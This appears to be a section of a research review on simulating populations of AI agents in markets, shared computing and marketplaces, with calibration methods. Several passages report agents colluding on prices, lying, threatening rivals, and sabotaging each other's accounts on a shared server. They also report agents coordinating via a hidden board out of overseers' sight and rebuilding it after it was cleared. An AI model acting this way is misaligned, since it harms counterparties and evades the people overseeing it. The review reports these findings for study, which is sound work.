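The simulation resamples real share returns from 8,312 trading days between 1990 and 2022, in blocks averaging 20 days, which preserves crashes and calm spells. Kohli based the providers' market shares on chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5 per cent. The correlation between different models, 0.48, comes from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. No large-scale data exist on how such agents trade, so Kohli assumed their share of the market and the number that use each risk rule.

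With those market shares, two randomly chosen agents use the same provider 66 per cent of the time. Kohli assumes that 40 per cent of the variation in an agent's view is specific to the client. The other 60 per cent is identical for agents with the same provider and has a correlation of 0.48 for agents with different ones. The average correlation between two agents' views is therefore

0.6 × (0.66 + 0.34 × 0.48) ≈ 0.49.

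That limits the effective number of independent investors to about 2.0, however many clients the agents serve. Even if no two agents had the same provider, the limit would rise only to 3.5.

Kohli also derives a multiplier for simultaneous selling. If price impact were proportional to the amount sold, the total price fall would be 1/(1 − κ) times the initial fall, where κ is the fire-sale ratio Ns/D for the agents' risk rules. Because κ rises with the agents' share of the market, the multiplier grows without limit as that share approaches a critical value.

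The full simulation never reached that point in its main range because, under the square-root rule, each extra sale moves the price less than the one before. To measure extreme losses, Kohli calculated how far the agents alone pushed the market down over five days, and took the fall that only 1 per cent of five-day periods exceeded. This threshold was 0.62 per cent when the agents held 1 per cent of the market, 1.41 per cent when they held 5 per cent, and 2.16 per cent when they held 15 per cent.

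This result depends on buyers staying in the market. In a robustness check, Kohli let the impact of each day's orders grow further in turbulent periods. The simulation remained stable when the impact could double, but when it could triple, prices collapsed in one of the three simulated economies.

### Crowding is different from market-wide selling

Kohli varied how concentrated the models were, from agents with fully independent views to agents that all relied on a single provider. Extreme market-wide losses hardly changed, and may have fallen slightly. An agent that prefers one share to another sells the second to buy the first. When thousands of agents have the same preference, they buy the same shares and push their prices too far, but most of the money stays in the market. Market-wide selling came mainly from the risk rules, which respond to the same rise in volatility by cutting all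 shareholdings at once.

The finding partly reflects how Kohli generates views, which are mostly about which shares to prefer. A language model might instead respond to frightening news by advising every client to sell everything. Kohli comes closer to this case in an experiment with false information, which made all agents of one provider too pessimistic for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05 per cent when that provider served 80 per cent of agents, but by only 0.19 per cent when it was one of ten equal providers. When the same pessimism reached every provider, the market fell by 1.2 to 1.3 per cent, however many providers there were.

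Kohli also replayed seven periods of real market stress with agents holding 10 per cent of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash, a fall of 39.7 per cent, by 8.6 percentage points. They added 2.5 points to the fall in 1998 and 1.8 in 2011, but made the 2008 fall 1.5 points smaller because they sold early and bought back before the market reached its lowest level. In this model, the agents therefore do the most harm in fast crashes. The 2020 figure may be too high, since the real prices already reflect selling by existing funds with volatility targets, and the replay adds the agents' selling to that.

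### A fragility index

A regulator could not run this simulation on the real industry, because agents' settings and clients' portfolios are private. Kohli therefore built a fragility index from market prices and the agents' combined trading. The index is an estimate of price impact times market volatility times the square root of the day-to-day variation in the agents' net orders, all divided by 1 − κ. Firms could supply the combined trading figure without revealing any client's trades.

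To test the index, Kohli generated 240 simulated economies with random settings and used the first half of each to forecast extreme losses in the second. On 80 economies kept out of the fitting, the index explained 56 per cent of the variation in losses. The agents' share of the market explained 23 per cent, and provider concentration explained none. Leaving κ out of the index made no difference, so the forecast depended on the size and volatility of the trading. All 240 economies have the kind of price impact that the index assumes, so the index might do much worse in a real market.

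### Which remedies worked

Kohli tested each remedy on the same simulated clients, views and share returns:

| Change | Extreme market-wide losses |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant provider | No measurable change |
| More weight on each client's circumstances | 3 to 6 per cent larger |
| Random noise added to agents' views | Up to 12 per cent larger |
| Trades spread over 5 or 10 days | 24 or 36 per cent smaller |
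| Different risk-rule settings for different agents | 43 to 52 per cent smaller |
| A cap on the agents' combined trading when it becomes heavy | 27 to 59 per cent smaller |
| Five-day trading, varied settings and a cap together | 63 per cent smaller |

The tightest cap restricted trading on 54 per cent of days, so it would be hard to justify. The combined remedy used a looser cap, which applied on only 0.7 per cent of days. The combination had no measurable cost for clients, and it still reduced extreme losses by 59 to 70 per cent when Kohli changed other assumptions, including the price-impact rule and the number of agents.

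The best remedy depends on the agents' risk rule. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings cut extreme losses by 65 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for slower trading. When every agent had a drawdown rule, slower trading cut extreme losses by 34 per cent and varying the settings had no measurable effect. Kohli's simplified mathematics had favoured slower trading for volatility targets and varied settings for drawdown rules, so a regulator who relied on it alone could have chosen the weaker remedy.

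### Fleets built on one model

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, take a different view of what regulators should do. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, but the paper's views are their own. They study populations of agents that share a model, which they call fleets, and consider any kind of harm the agents might cause. Their mathematics doesn't include share prices or order books.

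In Nagaraj and Lee's basic model, each agent causes some harm of its own, and a shock such as a bad model update sometimes hits the whole fleet. In their example, the agents' own harm averages 0.15 units, and the shock has a 3 per cent chance of adding 1 unit per agent, so the expected harm per agent is 0.18. They then average the harm per agent over the worst 5 per cent of cases. In a very large fleet, the agents' own harm averages out to 0.15, but the shock occurs in three-fifths of those worst cases, so the average is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. Adding more agents cannot lower this average, but without the shared shock it would fall to 0.15.

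This result is almost unavoidable if we assume that the agents' own harms are independent and that their average exposure to the shock does not shrink as the fleet grows. The theorem does not establish how likely the shock is or how much harm it would do, which is the difficult question for a regulator.

Nagaraj and Lee also consider faults that spread from agent to agent, for example when a hacked agent uses shared passwords to reach others. If an agent has c connections on average and passes the fault along each with probability q, it infects about cq others. Outbreaks stay small when cq is below 1 but can reach a large part of the fleet when it is higher, about 80 per cent when cq is 2. Dividing that fleet into four isolated groups limits an outbreak that starts in one place to 20 per cent of the fleet, but an attacker who starts one in every group can still reach 80 per cent. The calculation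 assumes random connections and independent transmission. Nagaraj and Lee expect a threshold in other kinds of network too, though not at exactly the same value.

Agents that exchange messages can also persuade each other to do harm. Suppose cq is 0.8, so the fleet looks safe, but each compromised agent also persuades another 0.4 agents on average. The total of 1.2 is above the threshold, and an outbreak can reach 31 per cent of the fleet. The two numbers can be added only if an agent persuaded to do harm can also pass on the technical fault.

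Nagaraj and Lee chose all these parameters to illustrate how the mechanisms work. They describe estimating the parameters from real deployments as the central open problem.

### Would using more models help?

Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring cannot remove the risk from a shared model, so regulators should limit dependence on any single model before something goes wrong. Kohli disagrees, because adding providers did not reduce market-wide selling in the simulation. He recommends targeting the synchronised risk rules instead.

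The two papers disagree less than this suggests, because they mostly analyse different events. Nagaraj and Lee's shock is a failure of the shared model. In Kohli's closest equivalent, false pessimism at one provider, replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones cut the market's fall by about four-fifths. Kohli's main remedies are for agents that all work as intended but whose risk rules make them sell at the same time, which a limit on model concentration would do little to prevent.

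Nagaraj and Lee also describe a danger that remains even if no two agents share a model, which is that all of them imitate their peers more under stress. With illustrative numbers, the expected harm in this case is 0.17 and the average over the worst 5 per cent of cases is 0.29, even in a very large fleet. Nobody has tested whether AI agents imitate each other more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee suggest testing this by repeating Hansen and Lee's herding experiment with less time to decide or with conflicting signals.

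Mixing models can also create instability. When *Machine Spirits* (2026) put six different language models in one simulated market, repeated runs of the same mix ended very differently, and some produced bubbles. Outcomes varied less in markets with only one model. In the simulated pricing markets of *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), mixing did not itself destabilize prices, but one model that kept changing its prices could stop the market from settling. Four Gemini agents settled on stable prices in 19 of 20 runs, while two Gemini and two GPT agents did so in only one of 20. A regulator who required firms to use several models would still need to test the particular mix.

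*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) proposes combining several language models with fixed optimisation programs that do not depend on the models. This could protect one firm from a language model's mistakes. But if many firms ran the same risk program with the same settings, they would recreate the problem in Kohli's simulation.

### What a simulation would have to measure

Data on the agents' total trading could not settle the disagreement. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a shared weakness, contagion and imitation can all make agents act together, and that these three causes look alike in aggregate data. A simulation can separate the causes by changing one at a time.

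A tester could put language-model agents into Kohli's market and compare four populations, using either one model or several, with either identical or varied risk rules. Each population would face the same ordinary rise in volatility, fault in one model, and alarming news sent to every agent. To measure imitation, the tester would also need to run each case with and without letting the agents see each other's trades and messages.

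The tester should mainly measure net selling across the whole market, separately from switching between shares. If using several models reduces only the switching, Kohli's distinction holds. If it also reduces net selling when volatility rises, Nagaraj and Lee's limit would help in ordinary sell-offs as well as after a model failure. The tester should also measure the correlation of the agents' orders, ρ, separately in calm and stressed periods, because an average over both could hide a sharp rise during a crash. Such measurements are not yet available from real markets; *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found none in the studies of live AI trading it reviewed.

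The answer may depend on whether a fixed rule or the language model decides when to cut risk. Kohli's agents follow a fixed rule, which works the same way whichever model they use. If the language models decided instead, agents with the same model might all sell at the same point, and model concentration could then cause the market-wide selling that Kohli attributes to risk rules. A tester should therefore run the four populations twice, once with fixed risk rules and once with the language models deciding when to sell.

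## Tests of AI agent groups outside financial trading

In a simulated market, one agent's sale lowers a price, and the lower price hurts everyone who holds the same asset. Agents that share a computer or write software together have no balance sheets and often no prices. To test them the same way, a tester has to find another quantity that each agent's actions change and the other agents respond to, such as a computer system's free capacity. The tester also has to decide what counts as harm to the group, since there is no market index to watch.

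### Marketplaces

When an agent haggles over a used bicycle, a low price does not make anyone outside the sale poorer. A more useful measure than price is the gains from trade, which are the most the buyer would pay minus the least the seller would accept. If those amounts are $80 and $40, a sale at any price in between creates gains of $40. A group of agents does badly when it fails to realise such gains, or when one side captures nearly all of them.

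In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade, their prices and their preferred bargaining style, and the answers became their agent's instructions. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack without asking the participants for approval. Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time, and in the other two each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants later exchanged their goods according to one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

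Because the people and their belongings were the same in every copy of the market, Anthropic could isolate the effect of the model. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less; the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect once Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them.

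The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. User complaints would therefore be a poor way to detect this kind of harm after deployment. A test with only Haiku agents would not have shown it either, because nobody in that market would have had a better negotiator.

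Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested trading without money. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, had a five-minute chat with Claude about their reading tastes, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books themselves, so that Anthropic could check how well the agents understood their tastes. An agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61 per cent of pairs of books, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but agents with this accuracy could still make many swaps that look good to them and disappoint their owners.

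Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. It then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in the earlier project, the choice of model affected the negotiations more than the instructions did.

A simulation without people would probably have missed the main problem, because it would have scored each swap by what the agent believed its owner wanted. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner the exact model of snowboard he already had, which shows how that belief can differ from what the owner actually wants.

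### When agents know too much about each other

Agents can also do worse as a group when they have more information. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, ran identical markets with ten language models and changed only what each agent knew about the others. One market was an auction with three buyers and three sellers, all copies of the same model. Each buyer wanted one unit and each seller had one. Each agent submitted one price without seeing the others'. The program paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price, and the auction stopped at the first pair whose bid was too low.

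Under coarse disclosure, the agents knew how the buyers ranked by the value they placed on the item and how the sellers ranked by cost. Under full disclosure, they knew the exact values and costs. This extra detail reduced the share of the available gains that the agents realised:

| Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
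| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The auction still paired the right buyers and sellers. If every profitable pair had traded, the Opus and Grok agents would have realised more than 99 per cent of the possible gains. But some of these pairs didn't trade because the buyer bid less than the seller asked. Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and the seller's cost is 40. If they know only the rankings, the buyer might bid 70 and the seller ask 50, so they trade at 60 and each gains 20. If each can see the other's figure, the buyer might bid 45 and the seller ask 75, so they don't trade and neither gains anything.

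A single seller tested against a fixed list of generous bids would do better by asking for more. The loss appears only when the buyers respond to the same information by offering less.

In a second game, where two agents negotiated a swap of two kinds of goods, the effect of full disclosure depended on the model. It reduced GPT-6 Sol's share of the possible gains from 97.7 to 90.8 per cent but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1 to 85.6 per cent. With ten kinds of goods, good swaps were harder to find without full disclosure, and it raised the realised gains of nine of the ten models. A marketplace designer therefore can't assume that a disclosure rule that works in one kind of market, or for one model, will work for another. In auctions, full disclosure also lowered gains when different models were used together. Erdogan and colleagues tried all six pairings of four models, and the gains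 of every pairing fell by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. Their error estimates cover differences between markets but not the variation in a model's replies to the same prompt, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

Another concern is that competing sellers may collude. In a pricing game in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost each tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct messages, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. These results agree with the pricing experiments on collusion described earlier.

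Real data on groups of trading agents are scarce. Project Deal comes closest, but it is more like four trials of one small deployment than a simulation checked against reality. All four runs had the same people and belongings, and the participants did not know which run was real. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic had not made the market especially competitive. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. The commerce was real, but only one agent ran the business. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, an open-source environment that Erdogan and colleagues mention, has agents for both customers and businesses, but the market is simulated. Erdogan and colleagues say that studies of deployed agents are still needed to learn how far their findings apply.

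### Shared work and shared resources

When agents share a computer system, its capacity plays the same role as market depth in finance. Suppose a system can run 100 jobs an hour and picks them at random from all requests. Ten agents send 20 requests each, so each gets about 10 jobs done. If one agent doubles its requests to 40, it gets about 18 done. If all ten double their requests, each gets about 10 again, and the system has to handle twice as many requests. A test of one agent would make frequent requests look like a good strategy.

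Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

Agents built on the same model are especially prone to this because they tend to make the same choices. In an early version of another experiment, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their separate copies of the code the same name. That clash was harmless, but the same tendency could lead many agents to seek the same scarce resource at once.

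*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of 15 ways groups of agents can fail. Each simulation has fixed rules and a measure of failure that the researchers chose in advance and that does not depend on the agents' own reports. To isolate a cause, the researchers keep the agents' roles, instructions and goals the same and change one feature of the interaction, such as who can talk to whom or whether one agent has leader status. They repeat each version several times.

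In one simulation, agents compete for a limited supply of cheap computing time and can pay a fee to guarantee their place in the queue. Huang and colleagues vary the fee and record how often a few agents keep capturing the cheap time while others leave jobs unfinished. If that frequency changes when only the fee has changed, the fee is the likely cause. A tester could track the remaining cheap time much as one would track a bank's remaining capital.

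Several kinds of failure recurred across the experiments:

- Sellers drifted towards high prices without any channel for making an agreement, and pairs of agents sped up each other's jobs while delaying everyone else's. Telling agents to behave fairly or not to collude was often not enough when the rules of the environment still rewarded them for doing so.
- Groups sided with the majority, even when the agent acting as moderator had started out with the opposite view. They also preferred a plan backed by a high-status agent to one that met the required standards.
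- Agents with fixed roles carried on with their tasks when conditions changed, and did not stop to ask for clarification. They did worst when their instructions were moderately ambiguous. Very clear instructions told them what to do, and very vague ones left them free to adapt.

Huang and colleagues count all of these as emergent risks. The label is convincing for the contest over computing time, but less so for deference to authority. A simpler test might catch that by sending one real agent scripted messages from a supposed superior. Anthropic used a similar design to test whether agents notice lies. One agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 per cent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent. Scripted scouts can reveal a weakness like this, but they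 can't start a spiral because they don't respond to the agent.

Another of Anthropic's experiments compared groups of four agents with a single agent. Each group had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four agents knew favoured the worse option, and the facts that would have settled the question were split among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. After a discussion, groups using most of the models chose correctly in only 17 to 36 per cent of 400 trials, although Mythos 5 groups managed about 85 per cent. The agents either did not mention what only they knew or did not press it once the others seemed to agree. A developer who tested only a single agent would have missed this problem.

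### Larger groups and conflicting instructions

The number of agents matters too. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game and measured the proportion of their proposed changes that ended up in the shared code. This proportion fell as the groups grew, steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At 80 agents, the Sonnet agents proposed 876 changes and the Opus agents 980, and most were left unfinished. A developer who tested only ten agents would have overestimated the proportion for a deployment of 80.

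Counting accepted changes can also be misleading. All the groups produced bad games, including those with high acceptance rates. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with real work on shared files. A tester who wants to know whether agents can cooperate therefore needs to measure how much they depend on each other as well as how much they finish.

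The most serious conflict arose when Anthropic told each of three copies of a model to convert the same program to a different programming language, without mentioning the other two. Although any one of these instructions would have been harmless by itself, the agents competed for control of their shared server and soon treated each other as saboteurs. They disabled one another's accounts and ran programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcing the others out or did not settle.

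Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in a real deployment, but did not report how often it had happened there. Companies could measure how often it happens more easily than in a marketplace, because computer systems routinely record requests, rejected jobs and changes to code. Public evidence consists mostly of incidents. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes two cases from 2026 in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic coordinated through unintended channels during cybersecurity tests they were supposed to do independently. Such cases show that unplanned coordination happens outside experiments designed to produce it, but not how common it is, because nobody has published the number of similar groups that behaved as intended.

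### Groups that run for a long time

Most of these experiments lasted a few hours or a fixed number of rounds, but AI Village, a project by the research group AI Digest, has run for more than a year. Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The project began with four agents. The agents share a goal, have their own virtual computers and files that serve as memory, and can communicate by group chat, email and shared documents.

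When agents work from shared files, messages and documents, this accumulated record plays the role that price plays in a market. Each agent acts on what the others left behind, so a mistake can outlast the conversation in which it arose. The record is harder to track than a price or a queue because it has no natural unit. One option is to count the agents that have adopted a practice and how many others each of them persuades. The practice can keep spreading if each adopter persuades more than one other agent on average, similar to the threshold in Nagaraj and Lee's model of faults spreading through a fleet.

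Short tests can miss a problem that seems to stop but later returns. In the OpenAI incident, the agents left each other messages on a hidden board. OpenAI cleared the board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. A test that ended soon after the board was cleared would have suggested that the coordination had stopped. Anderson argues that repeated clearing could favour the groups with the most persistent goals. He also cites work by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that it is easy for now to prevent harmful ideas from spreading between agents. But he suspects that researchers find it hard to invent the kinds of ideas that would really spread.

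A short test can also make agents look worse than they are. In the fight over programming languages, some Mythos agents locked the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. If the test had stopped at the lockout, those runs would have been counted as victories by force.

Erdogan and colleagues found something similar when a buyer and a seller bargained over one item. They scored an equal split of the gains as 1, a 90–10 split as 0.36 and no deal as 0. In two-message bargaining, one agent made an offer and the other could only accept or reject it. When the agents had full information, GPT-6 Sol's agreements scored an average of 0.06 with two messages and 0.83 with six. More messages did not help every model. Grok 4.7 sellers that made the first offer still took 98.7 per cent of the gains with six messages. A tester needs to lengthen the interaction until the results stop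 changing, and the length needed may differ between models.

AI Village lets people observe agents using ordinary tools over long periods, so it is partly a real deployment. But nobody can rerun a year of it with one rule changed, as Anthropic could with its trading floors, so it is better for discovering unexpected behaviour than for establishing what caused it.

### Guidance for whole systems

Australia's Gradient Institute has written guidance for organisations whose agents interact. Its *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* led to a follow-up by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, prepared for the Australian government. The follow-up divides deployments by how much common governance the agents have:

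- **Singular governance:** one organisation controls every agent. It can copy the whole population and test it.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations use a shared environment under agreed rules. A realistic test would need them to provide copies of their agents or run a joint trial.
- **Open environments:** agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. A tester has to guess which other agents will be there.

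At each successive level, both the controls and the information needed for a simulation are further out of the deploying organisation's reach. Nearly all the experiments in these three settings belong to the first level, because one company or research team chose every agent, even when the agents represented people with conflicting interests. Their evidence is therefore weakest for open environments. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect current trends to lead to such an environment, a vast, unplanned agent economy closely connected to the human one. They suggest thinking of agent economies as sandboxes that can be more or less sealed off. A well-sealed one would be easier to reproduce in a test, and a mistake inside it would do less damage outside.

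The controls that Reid and colleagues recommend depend on methods that still have gaps, and they list the evaluation of multi-agent systems as one such gap. Developers have published little to fill it. In August 2026, Anderson found only two examples of such evaluations in system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model and its tests. One was a set of basic tests of how well groups of Claude Opus 5 agents perform. The other was Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses.

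Vending-Bench Arena shows how such a test can be useful. In it, Claude lied to others, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents. It disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

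## Calibration: fitting the simulation to data

Vending-Bench Arena did not need realistic numbers to show that Claude would form cartels. Realistic numbers matter more when a tester wants to compare two position limits or forecast how far prices will fall. Calibration means choosing values for the simulation's parameters, such as how much an agent sells after a loss or how far a sale moves the price, so that the simulation's output matches data.

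Modellers can set a parameter by measuring it directly from records of what individuals did, by adjusting it until the simulation's overall output resembles the real market's, or by asking market participants how they would behave. Braun-Munzinger and colleagues used the first method for investors' withdrawals from bond funds and the second for five other constants.

The simplest way to set a simulation's values is to measure them directly. *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods* (Platt, 2019) gives the net worth of firms and the ages of homeowners as examples. Some records describe behaviour as well as circumstances. Borsos and colleagues cite a US model of thousands of banks in which the banks' decision rules come from observation.

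Other parameters do not appear in any record. In the Brock–Hommes model, a simulated stock market from 1998 that researchers often use to test calibration methods, traders switch between forecasting strategies according to recent profits. The share of traders using strategy h is

exp(βU<sub>h</sub>) / Σ exp(βU<sub>j</sub>),

where U is a strategy's recent profit, the sum covers all strategies, and β measures how readily traders switch. Suppose there are two strategies and one is ahead by one unit of profit. If β is 1, 73 per cent of traders use the better one, and if β is 5, 99 per cent do. No account statement lists β, so a modeller has to infer it from prices.

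### Asking firms what they would do

Past records may also say little about how a firm would act in a crisis unlike any before. In June 2023 the Bank of England began asking about 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and asset managers. In the final report on this system-wide exploratory scenario, the Bank of England (2024) describes it as the first exercise of its kind in the world. It resembled two steps of an agent-based model, with the firms' staff in place of decision rules:

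1. The Bank sent every firm the same imaginary two-week crisis, with daily figures for about 40 market variables. Yields on UK government bonds, known as gilts, rose by 1.15 percentage points. The gap between corporate and government yields widened by 1.3 points, and a hedge fund defaulted.
2. Starting from their real positions on 31 October 2023, the firms worked out their losses and cash needs. They reported what they would buy, sell, borrow or lend, and why.
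3. The Bank added up the answers, scaled them to cover firms outside the exercise, and looked for plans that did not fit together.
4. In the second round, it discussed the results with the firms, made conditions in the corporate bond and lending markets worse to reflect their combined reactions, and asked what they would change.

Much of the selling of sterling corporate bonds began with losses on other assets. Pension schemes invest in liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which use borrowed money to hold gilts. When gilt prices fell, these funds asked the schemes for £16.5 billion of new capital, and many schemes raised the money by selling assets from lists agreed in advance, almost regardless of price. Pension schemes and LDI funds placed orders to sell about £4 billion of corporate bonds, insurers £1.5 billion, and banks and other investors' funds about £1 billion each.

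Banks acting as dealers were willing to take on only about £4 billion of these bonds, and five banks accounted for 85 per cent of that. About £3 billion of sell orders went unfilled. After the Bank lowered prices further in the second round, some insurers and pension schemes bought, but about £2 billion of orders remained unfilled.

Other potential buyers expected to need weeks or even months to buy. Some had given their money to managers who were not free to look for bargains, and others needed loans they were unlikely to get. Few kept spare cash, because it lowers returns in normal times. Investors also wanted time to study the companies behind the bonds and become confident that prices would recover.

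In the gilt market, buyers absorbed the £4.7 billion that funds and pension schemes sold. But these sales used up 70 per cent of what dealers would hold without charging more for the risk, and selling another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest.

Comparing the answers showed that the plans could not all succeed. More than half of the fund managers thought they could raise emergency cash through extra repo, which is short-term borrowing secured on bonds. Over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which no bank in the exercise would have lent more. A simulation in which each fund followed its own plan would have included loans that no bank was willing to make.

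In the exercise, the Bank also found no sign of a feared fire-sale loop in the corporate bond market. The fall in bond prices did not lead the firms to plan much further selling.

These statements are about an imaginary crisis, and the Bank warns that banks might be more cautious in a real one. They can also go out of date quickly. In October 2023 hedge funds as a group were lending cash in the gilt repo market, but by November 2024 they were borrowing about £50 billion. The Bank estimated that a 10 per cent cut in this borrowing during a similar shock could now cause up to £5 billion of extra gilt sales, more than doubling the total in the exercise. A second exercise, on private markets, has 46 participants, and the Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* page gives 2027 as the date for its final report.

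### The simulated method of moments

When a modeller can neither measure a parameter nor ask about it, the remaining option is to fit it to aggregate data such as market prices. The simulated method of moments is a common way to do this:

1. Choose a few summary statistics, or moments, of the real data, such as the volatility of daily returns.
2. Pick trial values for the unknown parameters, run the simulation many times, and average the same statistics over the runs.
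3. Square the difference between each simulated statistic and the real one, multiply it by a weight, and add up the results. Statistics that vary a lot by chance get less weight.
4. Change the parameters and repeat until this distance stops shrinking.

In an invented example, a market has daily volatility of 1.0 per cent and a kurtosis of 8. Kurtosis measures how common extreme moves are, and is 3 for a bell curve. By chance, volatility varies by about 0.1 and kurtosis by about 2 between samples, so the modeller divides each difference by those amounts before squaring it. The unknown parameter is the share of traders who follow momentum:

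| Momentum traders | Simulated volatility | Simulated kurtosis | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 4 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| 40% | 1.1% | 7 | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 |
| 60% | 1.5% | 12 | 25 + 4 = 29 |

The modeller would next try values around 40 per cent. This is easy with one parameter, but with many the search can stop at a set of values that fits better than similar sets but is not the best overall. The choice of statistics is also arbitrary. Volatility and kurtosis do not depend on the order of the daily returns, so matching both does not test whether bad days come together in a crash or are scattered over a year.

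### Bayesian estimation

The simulated method of moments produces one best set of values. Bayesian estimation instead gives a probability to every possible set, using the rule

P(θ | data) ∝ P(data | θ) × P(θ).

Here θ stands for the parameters. P(θ) is what the modeller believed about them before seeing the data, and P(data | θ), the likelihood, is the probability that the simulation would produce the real data with those parameters. A wide spread of probable values for a parameter means the data leave it uncertain.

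Hardly any agent-based model has a formula for the likelihood, so the method Platt tested estimates it by running the simulation, smoothing the output into a probability curve, and using the curve to find how probable each real observation is. The method treats the observations as independent, so it too ignores their order.

Platt compared this method with simulated moments and two other measures of distance. To know the right answers, he generated artificial data from models with known parameters and checked how closely each method recovered them. The table shows the distance between the true and estimated parameters, with the better of two search algorithms for simulated moments:

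| Test | Bayesian | Simulated moments |
|---|---|---|
| Simple time series, 1 parameter | 0.033 | 0.041 |
| Series with changing volatility, 2 parameters | 0.046 | 0.070 |
| Same series, 5 parameters | 0.168 | 0.652 |
| Random walk: time of a sudden change, out of 1,000 steps | 32 | 41 |
| Random walk: volatility before and after the change | 0.111 | 1.204 |
| Brock–Hommes market, 2 parameters | 0.152 | 0.159 |
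| Brock–Hommes market, 4 parameters | 0.290 | 0.245 |

Bayesian estimation had the lowest error in five of the seven tests when the other two distance measures are included in the comparison. Platt attributes one of the two exceptions to luck, because a different search with the same distance measure gave an error eight times as large. Each test used a single artificial series, so small differences in error, such as 0.152 versus 0.159, mean little.

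The random walk with a sudden change is the most relevant to crises. Its true volatility was 0.1 before the change and 0.2 after it, but the method of simulated moments estimated both at 1, the highest value allowed. Platt suggests that statistics calculated over a whole series work poorly for calibration when the series changes its behaviour partway through, as a market does when it goes from calm to crisis.

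Platt then tried Bayesian estimation on a UK housing model with about 100 parameters. With four parameters unknown, the estimates were reasonably close. With 19 unknown, 11 estimates were off by at most 15 per cent of the range searched, but five were off by more than 35 per cent. This was a favourable test because the housing model itself had produced the data, whereas a real market does not follow any model exactly.

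### Fewer and faster simulations

Every method so far needs many simulations, which is expensive when each one makes thousands of language model calls. Recent work has tried to reduce the number of simulations needed.

One approach is to run the full simulation with a limited number of parameter settings and train a fast stand-in to predict the results. The modeller uses the stand-in to search for better settings, then checks only the best candidates in the full simulation. *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (2026) combines stand-ins with two search methods, one that recombines the best settings and one that moves a group of settings towards the best found so far.

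A neural network can also estimate the parameters. The modeller trains it on pairs of parameters and simulated data, and it then turns real data into a probability distribution over the parameters. *Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model* (2026) uses neural networks to estimate the parameters of a simulated job market. *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (2026) adapts a network trained for one set of conditions to another with a limited number of new simulations. This could help when an update to an AI model makes an earlier fit obsolete.

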